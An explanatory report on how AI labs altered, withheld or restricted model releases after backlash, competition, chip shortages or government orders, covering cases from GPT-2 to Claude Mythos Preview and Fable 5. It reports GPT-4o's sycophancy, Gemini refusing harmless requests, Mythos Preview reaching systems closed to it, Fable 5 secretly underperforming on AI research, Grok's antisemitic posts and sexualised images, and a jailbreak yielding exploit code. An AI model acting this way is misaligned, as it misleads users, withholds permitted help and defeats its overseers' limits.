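On 15 April 2025 OpenAI changed the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Until then it had assessed each frontier model's ability to persuade people, as well as its ability to help with hacking or biological weapons. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would no longer test for persuasion before release. Instead, it would rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and watch for misuse after release. In effect, OpenAI's general policy on elections became to launch models and then block misuse.

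OpenAI's reason was that the framework should cover only severe dangers that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible, and it thought persuasion didn't meet this standard. An outside AI safety researcher, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found this reasonable because persuasion is vaguer than a chemical attack and hard to evaluate before release.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects political deepfakes, called the change a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply trying to increase revenue. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, objected that persuasion can be extremely dangerous for children or for people living under authoritarian governments. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was less alarmed and thought OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to regulators and its own usage rules.

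In the new framework's clause on rivals' releases, OpenAI said it would relax its requirements only after confirming that the risks had changed. It also said it would publicly announce any such adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, replied that competitive pressure, not safety, governed its decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it a race to the bottom. OpenAI hadn't rushed to release Sora, which stayed private for five months after Kling and Runway opened to the public, but it hadn't promised to be as patient again.

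Adler criticised a different cut in the framework's testing requirements but was glad that OpenAI had updated a document that the law didn't require. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology also welcomed the openness, but feared that companies would drop risks from their frameworks just as their models came close to posing them. Under the old rules, OpenAI could not release a model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. None of its published assessments had rated a model that high for persuasion, so the rule had probably never delayed a launch.

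## Before and after: what labs changed following public backlash

OpenAI held back Sora and Voice Engine because it feared they would cause harm. When a backlash follows a product's release, outsiders can compare what the lab did before and after the backlash. The table does this for six cases. Its last column covers the lab's next main model, because a lab can change one product without delaying another.

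| Case | What angered people | First reaction | What the lab changed | Return | Next main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Galactica, Nov 2022 | False and racist text from a tool for scientists | After three days | Closed the public demo | Never | No known delay |
| Google's Gemini images, Feb 2024 | Historically false pictures, refusals to draw white people | Within days | Switched off images of people | Six months later | No known delay |
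| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery | Two days after the rollout | Restored the earlier version | Never | No known delay |
| OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, Aug 2025 | Loss of a familiar model | Within days | Restored it for paying users | Stayed until Feb 2026 | Already out |
| xAI's Grok posts, July 2025 | Antisemitism | Within a day | Restricted the account, deleted posts, edited its instructions | Within days | On time, a day later |
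| xAI's Grok images, Jan 2026 | Sexualised pictures of real people | About two weeks after launch | Charged for image tools, then blocked some edits | Never fully withdrawn | Late, for unclear reasons |

### Galactica and Gemini's pictures of people

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a set of language models trained on scientific knowledge. Meta "paused" it amid reports of racist, dangerous and incorrect answers, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) attributed the withdrawal to the model's invented facts and disappointing performance.

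Meta closed only the public demo. Anyone could still get the code, as The Conversation pointed out, and Meta's chief AI scientist complained about the public's reaction. Closing the demo would have achieved little if Meta had thought the model was dangerous, but it did stop ordinary users from producing more embarrassing examples, so reputational risk is the better explanation.

Meta never restored the Galactica demo, but it released its next large language model, LLaMA, 14 weeks later. Researchers had to apply for access. The backlash to Galactica may have encouraged this caution, although Meta had already required applications for its largest OPT model in May 2022.

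Google's Gemini chatbot caused an outcry in February 2024, three weeks after it began offering pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) described outrage at images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and at Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google disabled the feature on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, blamed two mistakes. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

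Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but gave no date. A few days later Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he hoped to have it back within weeks. It took six months, and in late August Google began offering pictures of people again, first to paying users, with a newer image model called Imagen 3.

The feature came back about five months later than the rough date Hassabis had given. The technical problem may have been harder than he expected, or Google may have become more careful after the outcry. The delay didn't affect Google's main models. The company opened Gemini 1.5 Pro to developers in April and introduced Gemini 1.5 Flash in May.

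### Two reversals over GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

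OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this fast because it still had a working earlier version and could return to it with little difficulty.

Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but small-scale trials showed that users liked it, and OpenAI trusted the trials. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. For the update, it had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

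After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty block a launch, even when they were hard to measure. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. These promises could delay later models, but OpenAI did not visibly pause releases at the time. In mid-May, it added GPT-4.1, which was already available to developers, to ChatGPT.

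The next outcry came when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of their posts and found that 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, such as companionship. Other users complained that they had built their work around GPT-4o and lost access without warning. Japanese speakers were upset too, and *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) includes a comment from one who had cried all morning.

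OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the older model's warmth. It said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had friendlier personalities and more ways to customise them. The backlash changed the design of the next models, but there is no sign that it changed their release dates.

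GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people. If the figure includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among users who had access to it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed about 57,000 posts from the movement to keep GPT-4o, including complaints about the notice period and the pace of the retirement.

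This time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision, though developers could still use the model through its API. GPT-5.1 was one of the replacements that the protests had shaped. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March, only four months after its launch, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Grok 4 launches a day after the outcry

On 4 July 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Four days later Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It had repeated a trope popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office.

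xAI restricted the chatbot's account, deleted posts and removed an instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect statements, as The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model* reported. But CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* reported that Musk presented the company's new flagship in a livestream the day after the antisemitic posts. Musk had said in June that Grok 4 would arrive just after 4 July, so it came out roughly on time.

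xAI apologised on 12 July, three days after the launch. On 17 July Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the missing safety documents. The politicians' letter to Musk is dated 21 July. The anger had only one day to affect the launch, and most of the formal criticism came too late. Still, a company that feared for its reputation could easily have postponed a livestream by a week. xAI treated the posts as a fault in the instructions for one account, which it could fix without touching the new model.

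The scandal may have affected OpenAI more than xAI. Around the time of xAI's apology, Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* suggested that OpenAI wanted to avoid a disaster like Grok's. Altman said only that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI had already delayed the model once, before Grok's posts, and had good reason to be careful anyway because an open-weight release can't be reversed. It released two open-weight models on 5 August.

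### Who made xAI restrict Grok's images?

In December 2025 xAI let users on X edit images with Grok. People could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people in the following weeks, some of which showed children.

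xAI at first answered journalists' questions with the words "legacy media lies", PBS reported. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026. Three Democratic senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, in Senator Wyden's office's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. In the same week as Ofcom's approach, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images, but it also turned the tool into something xAI could charge for.

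Malaysia and Indonesia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, the day California announced its own investigation, X said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the limit also covered paying subscribers. X also promised to stop Grok from generating such images where they were illegal.

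xAI restricted these images only where the law did, even though users were angry everywhere. Governments therefore probably had more influence over this geographical block than users did.

Apple put pressure on xAI privately. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* relayed an NBC News report about a letter Apple sent to the three senators on 30 January. According to the letter, Apple found that X and Grok both broke its rules, and it rejected xAI's first fix because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again, warning that it could remove the app. It approved Grok after further changes.

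Apple was writing to senators who had demanded that it act, so it had an incentive to sound tough. But it reported a specific act, rejecting an update, and xAI couldn't get its app approved without satisfying Apple. Apple also had power over the separate Grok app that Ofcom lacked. Ofcom (2026) explained that British law didn't let it investigate the creation of illegal images in that app, because the law mainly covers content that users share with one another or find through search.

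Without the dates of Apple's rejections, it is hard to tell whether xAI introduced its 14 January limits in response to Apple, California or both. Public anger alone hadn't produced a serious restriction, though it probably prompted politicians and regulators to act.

In October, Ofcom still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom also described one change that it clearly caused. When it told X that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography, X immediately fixed the flaw, which had little to do with Grok.

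The January limits didn't stop the abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March. An AI model screened 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced an image, and a person checked the 2,643 that it flagged. In 1,526 of them, or about 3%, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. (In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented.)

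Only 5% of those conversations included a request for a bikini or other swimwear, which xAI had specifically restricted, while 42% included a request to remove clothing or show more of the body. xAI may have blocked the requests it named but missed many of the others, or users may have preferred other requests. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so suspending a few accounts could have prevented many of the images. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable figures from before January, so they can't measure how much the limits reduced the abuse.

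Later reports also found problems. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised pictures when users told it the subjects hadn't consented.

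### Changing a product or delaying the next one

In all six cases the lab changed a product that people were already using, but there is no good evidence that the backlash delayed any lab's next main model. xAI comes closest to being an exception. R&D World reported that its next major model, Grok 5, had already missed a planned launch at the end of 2025 and was rumoured for the first quarter of 2026. It did not come out that quarter, and in July the company, by then called SpaceXAI, instead released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as its smartest model yet.

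The images scandal could have contributed to the later delay, but it can't explain the earlier one. Grok 5 was also rumoured to be much larger than its predecessor, which would have made it harder to train. xAI kept releasing models in the meantime. Grok 4.20 reached general availability on Google's cloud service on 14 April, according to Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*.

Labs have a financial reason to respond to backlash by changing the product rather than delaying a release. Restoring an old version or blocking one kind of request costs little and directly addresses the complaint. Postponing a flagship model gives up weeks of revenue and may not address the complaint at all. For example, delaying GPT-5.1 would not have helped users who wanted GPT-4o back.

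Famous cases exaggerate how often companies change anything. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used an AI model to classify the responses to 1,060 incidents involving AI, from chatbots to self-driving cars:

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 11% |
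| Permanent or long-term end of a product or feature | 4% |

Together, the last three responses cover at most about a quarter of incidents. These figures don't show what usually follows a backlash, because Xiao and colleagues found a public outcry in only 9% of cases. The smallest shares are also rough, because the model's labels for responses were 87% accurate when checked against human judgements.

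Companies may respond mainly when the press is paying attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 48 incidents that had drawn an official response and found 638 news reports about them, an average of 13 each. But a company's response also generates news, which could account for some of the coverage.

### Delays that leave no trace

Xiao and colleagues sorted responses into ten types, and postponing a future product isn't one of them. Postponement may be rare, but it would also be very hard to find in public incident reports, their main source. They acknowledge that such sources can miss changes companies make internally.

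Counting only public cases can make it seem that public anger changes released products far more often than it delays new models. Suppose anger leads labs to change ten released features and postpone ten unreleased models. Users notice nine of the changes because they use the features every day, but outsiders learn of only two postponements because labs rarely announce launch dates far in advance.

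Models that labs never launch are even harder to count. Google kept LaMDA from the public partly because it feared embarrassment, and outsiders know this only because journalists learned what its leaders had told staff. After seeing what happened to Grok, other labs could have shelved companion chatbots or image editors without telling anyone the products existed.

Some hidden delays become public. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed its largest model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it. Meta had never publicly committed to a date. If public anger regularly delayed flagship models, we would expect similar leaks about those delays. The scarcity of such leaks is some, but not strong, evidence that these delays are uncommon, because fear of a scandal may be known only to a few executives, while hundreds of engineers may know that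 a model is disappointing.

A backlash can also affect releases long after it fades. Before OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o over complaints that the model flattered users, the company's tests for problems such as deception mostly tracked progress and didn't block launches. OpenAI then promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason not to launch. In September 2026, 17 months after the rollback, it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about the model's behaviour. The promise may have contributed to the delay, but no public statement seems to connect the two, and OpenAI might well have held the model back under its old rules.

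## Three delayed or restricted releases whose motives are disputed

Some delays are public from the start, and people dispute only the reason. OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and an open-weight model in 2025, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026. Each time the lab cited safety, while critics suspected the real reason was publicity, competition or a shortage of chips. Later events make some of these suspicions less plausible but rarely establish the lab's motive.

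### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes. In February 2019 it published the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). It withheld the others because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

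Between these stages OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate groups, and it talked to policymakers in defence and intelligence. It also gave four research groups access to the larger versions. One group, at Cornell University, found that successive increases in the model's size brought smaller gains in its ability to fool human readers.

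In public forums, OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone was doing it. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues couldn't rule out misuse by governments or other highly skilled groups. They also thought press coverage of the February announcement had caused the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have given some people the idea of misusing the model.

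Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine-learning research at Nvidia, complained that the company was spreading hype and fear while making its work harder to reproduce. The attention was useful to OpenAI, which set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But OpenAI had already gained that attention with the February announcement and didn't need nine months of monitoring to keep it. The delay is still weak evidence of sincerity, because GPT-2 wasn't a commercial product and OpenAI lost little by waiting.

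The delay gave OpenAI information and gave other people time to prepare, but it didn't make the model any safer. Holding the model back also became less useful over time, because students in Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group published its version. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, OpenAI's fears turned out to be overblown. They could still have been sincere, since nobody had released a text generator this good before.

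### The open-weight model in 2025

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice, giving different reasons. On 10 June 2025, Sam Altman moved the launch from June to later in the summer, writing that the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

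People can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI therefore had to test what its model could do after such retraining.

Some people suspected that a rival's launch mattered more, because OpenAI might not have wanted its own model to look worse. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released the weights of its powerful Kimi K2 model within a day of Altman's second announcement.

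OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. It also published tests of a version of the larger model that its researchers had retrained to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. This version was still less capable in these areas than o3, which OpenAI already sold and had rated below its high-risk threshold.

One would expect these tests if OpenAI's stated reason was true, but they don't prove that testing caused the delay, because OpenAI may have planned them all along. Outsiders never saw the July version, so they can't check whether OpenAI improved it in response to Kimi K2. Three weeks is long enough to tune a large model, though too short to train one from scratch. Kimi K2 also wasn't a close substitute for OpenAI's model, since it had more than eight times as many parameters and needed far more hardware.

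Safety is therefore the better-supported explanation for the July postponement. By Altman's own account, it wasn't the reason for the one in June.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it to about 50 organisations (around 40 in some reports) that build or maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic withheld the model from the public mainly because the model's skill at hacking would help attackers as well as defenders.

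According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, didn't require it to hold the model back. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Doing so voluntarily is a stronger signal of caution than following a rule, but it also makes other motives more plausible.

Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded less than 1% of the time, while Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time. The test left out Firefox's other defences, so these attacks wouldn't have taken over a real user's computer. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The 1,000 runs that uncovered this and several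 other bugs cost about $20,000 in computing.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that these skills came from general improvements rather than special training in hacking. If so, other labs could expect their next models to have similar skills, and defenders had limited time to prepare.

The model could also cause damage by accident. Anthropic's staff had seen a few dozen significant incidents in which it took reckless measures to finish a task, sometimes getting into systems the company had deliberately closed to it. The worst incidents came from early versions. Coding assistants often run on a customer's own computer, where a model skilled at hacking could do more harm by mistake than an ordinary chatbot could.

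### The publicity explanation

Altman described Anthropic's warnings as marketing based on fear. The restriction gave Anthropic good publicity. The company was reportedly preparing to go public, and its partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, said that Project Glasswing "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", but he also considered it a responsible safety initiative (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*).

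Anthropic gave the partners $100 million in credits to use the model and donated another $4 million to open-source security. Even with the credits counted at full price, this was less than two days of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $30 billion a year. That is a small price for a campaign that reached the security chiefs of the world's largest companies. The gifts are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was sincere, and the sales it gave up matter much more as evidence.

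The publicity explanation would be far stronger if Anthropic had invented or greatly exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April, was two or three months ahead.

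Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw it already knows about. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but Epoch AI noted that partners were also spending far more to look for them. The model reported one minor flaw and four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that several AI scanners had already examined. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools.

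So the danger was real, at least for exploits, although the budget may explain some of the excitement about newly discovered flaws. Marketing may still have been a motive, because an accurate warning can also be good publicity.

### The capacity explanation

Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and Anthropic was short of chips. A leaked draft announcement described the model as "very expensive for us to serve", although Understanding AI couldn't confirm that its copy was authentic. If it was, the draft is unusually good evidence of the cost, because Anthropic wrote it before anyone had accused the company of hiding a chip shortage.

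After using up their credits, partners paid $25 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than doubled since mid-February, and the company had already reduced usage limits for coders at busy times. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but told Nolan that Anthropic probably didn't have the chips to offer the model widely.

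Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told investors much the same. OpenAI had an obvious interest in persuading them that its rival lacked chips. Dario Amodei denied that capacity was the reason. Lee wrote that the accusation had grown louder by May, partly because Anthropic's service had become notoriously unreliable.

The shortage was almost certainly real, but it doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic chose customers by the work they did. Anthropic could have limited demand by offering the model to everyone at five times the price of Opus, or with strict usage limits. Instead it picked organisations responsible for important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. A lack of chips might explain why it preferred a small group to a public launch with long queues and angry subscribers, but it wouldn't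 explain the restriction to cybersecurity.

Understanding AI suggested another commercial motive, keeping the model away from competitors. Rivals had copied the main ideas behind OpenAI's o1 within months of its release. But Anthropic's partners included two competitors, Google and Microsoft, which received the model for security work only.

### OpenAI's restricted model a month later

Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to those of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 came close in less than three weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in three. Some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. The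 version that partners received succeeded in three of ten attempts on another of the institute's simulated networks, where every other model failed all ten.

On 7 May OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the new version mainly to refuse fewer security requests and didn't intend it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. In the company's example, the public model refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw, a version for verified defenders writes it, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber runs it against a live target.

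This weakens Altman's criticism. OpenAI also thought it unwise to give everyone unrestricted access to a model that was good at hacking, and limiting access helped it commercially in the same ways. A month earlier, it had offered the similar GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers, Neowin reported, so its security programme was broader than Anthropic's. In August OpenAI went further and delayed its next model, Astra, after tests showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

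But OpenAI had let the public use GPT-5.5 with safeguards, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview private. If GPT-5.5 was nearly as dangerous as Mythos Preview, Anthropic may have been too cautious, or it may not have had its safeguards ready or enough chips for a public launch. If Mythos Preview was well ahead, as Epoch AI concluded, Anthropic had more reason to wait.

### The public version in June

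On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to vetted partners. When a Fable 5 user asks for something risky in biology or cybersecurity, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic expected this to affect at most 5% of sessions and admitted that its filters would block some harmless requests.

The release fits Anthropic's explanation well, because the company added the safeguards it had said it was working on, but it also fits commercial explanations. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* noted that the launch showed investors how Anthropic could earn money from such a model without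 also selling its hacking skills.

Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. A lower price doesn't prove that the model cost less to run, but Anthropic had probably found a cheaper way to run it or more chips to run it on. Safeguards and capacity therefore both seem to have improved over the same nine weeks, so the release date alone can't show which one Anthropic had been waiting for. Outsiders also had little time to see whether Anthropic could meet demand, because a government order took both models offline three days later.

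Mythos 5 is more informative about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic priced it the same as Fable 5, but made Fable 5 available to everyone and sold Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. A chip shortage alone would have given Anthropic little reason to restrict just one version, whereas fear of misuse easily explains the difference.

Another restriction on Fable 5, largely unrelated to hacking, covered research on building advanced AI. At first the model deliberately gave worse help with this research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI the same month, calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the restriction so that the model would refuse or pass the request to a weaker model, and tell the user. The company could have meant the restriction to slow dangerous AI development or to hinder competitors, and it would do some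 of both.

| Observation | Caution | Publicity | Lack of chips | Protecting a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only selected partners get access in April | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Partners may use it only for cybersecurity | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| High price and limits on other models at busy times | Neutral | Neutral | Fits | Neutral |
| Google and Microsoft are partners | Fits | Fits | Neutral | Fits poorly |
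| Exploit skills are far above the trend | Fits | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| A cheaper public version with safeguards arrives in June | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Mythos 5 stays restricted at the same price | Fits | Neutral | Fits poorly | Neutral |

Caution fits more of the observations in the table than publicity does and is the most likely main reason for the restriction, though nothing in the table counts against either explanation. The publicity explanation is hard to disprove because almost anything a careful company does can improve its reputation, but that difficulty isn't evidence for it.

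### Caution that also pays

More than one of the motives in the table can apply to the same release. A lab that is short of chips gives up less revenue by holding back a new model out of caution, because the new model would take chips away from an older one.

Suppose a lab expects that nine more weeks of safety work would save it $500 million in losses from misuse. If the lab has plenty of chips, the new model would bring in an extra $100 million a week, so waiting would cost $900 million and the lab would release the model. If the lab is so short of chips that the model would add only $30 million a week, waiting would cost $270 million and the lab would hold the model back. But if the model were harmless, the lab would release it even during the shortage.

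In this example, the lab would not have delayed the release without both the danger and the chip shortage. It can truthfully say that it waited to make the model safer, even though its critics are right that it would have launched with more chips. It would be misleading only if it claimed that safety was the sole reason. Anthropic made that claim about Mythos Preview, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that safety mattered.

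Executives also lose less by waiting if they expect customers to admire their restraint. A reputation for safety is part of Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The company tries to raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He argues that this works only if Anthropic stays at the frontier, so the company needs commercial success for its safety strategy as well as for its investors.

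According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back these models from February to June. That period was about 15 weeks, counted from when staff got the first version. Labs normally use a model internally for weeks before releasing it, so only the nine weeks after the April announcement clearly count as extra waiting. Amodei was also answering a critic of Anthropic's safety record, so he had reason to emphasise the sacrifice.

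The same month, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. By that measure, defenders had a head start of about six months over people using the Chinese model, which was the low end of Anthropic's original estimate but long enough to be useful. GPT-5.5 came out only three weeks into that period, but its release didn't end the head start because OpenAI's safeguards kept most users from its full hacking skills.

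Anthropic's own motives may not explain all nine weeks of the restriction. According to Axios, the Wall Street Journal reported around the end of April that the White House had urged the company not to widen access to Mythos because of national security concerns. Anthropic had restricted the model weeks before that report, so the request is unlikely to explain the original decision. But it could have prolonged the restriction, since adding many more partners in May would have meant ignoring the White House.

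## Official records: orders, requests and laws that changed release dates

The White House's reported request about Mythos in the spring of 2026 was private, so outsiders can't tell how long it kept more partners from getting the model. In June the government intervened twice more, and both times the company announced it the same day, which makes it much easier to estimate how long those interventions kept models from users.

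### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to block every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

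The government didn't publish the directive, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under this law, Commerce can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. It has often used these letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but closing a product to all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented.

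The administration said it feared that hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that the finding was minor. In its own tests, every other model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could produce the same exploit code. It argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

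Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

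Ordinary users therefore lost Fable 5 for 19 days, though its launch date didn't change because it was already on sale. Anthropic wanted to keep selling the model and would almost certainly have done so without interruption if there had been no binding order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cited a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

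### Was the order political leverage?

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, which was reasonable because Commerce took no action against other companies' models, even though Anthropic said several could do the same thing.

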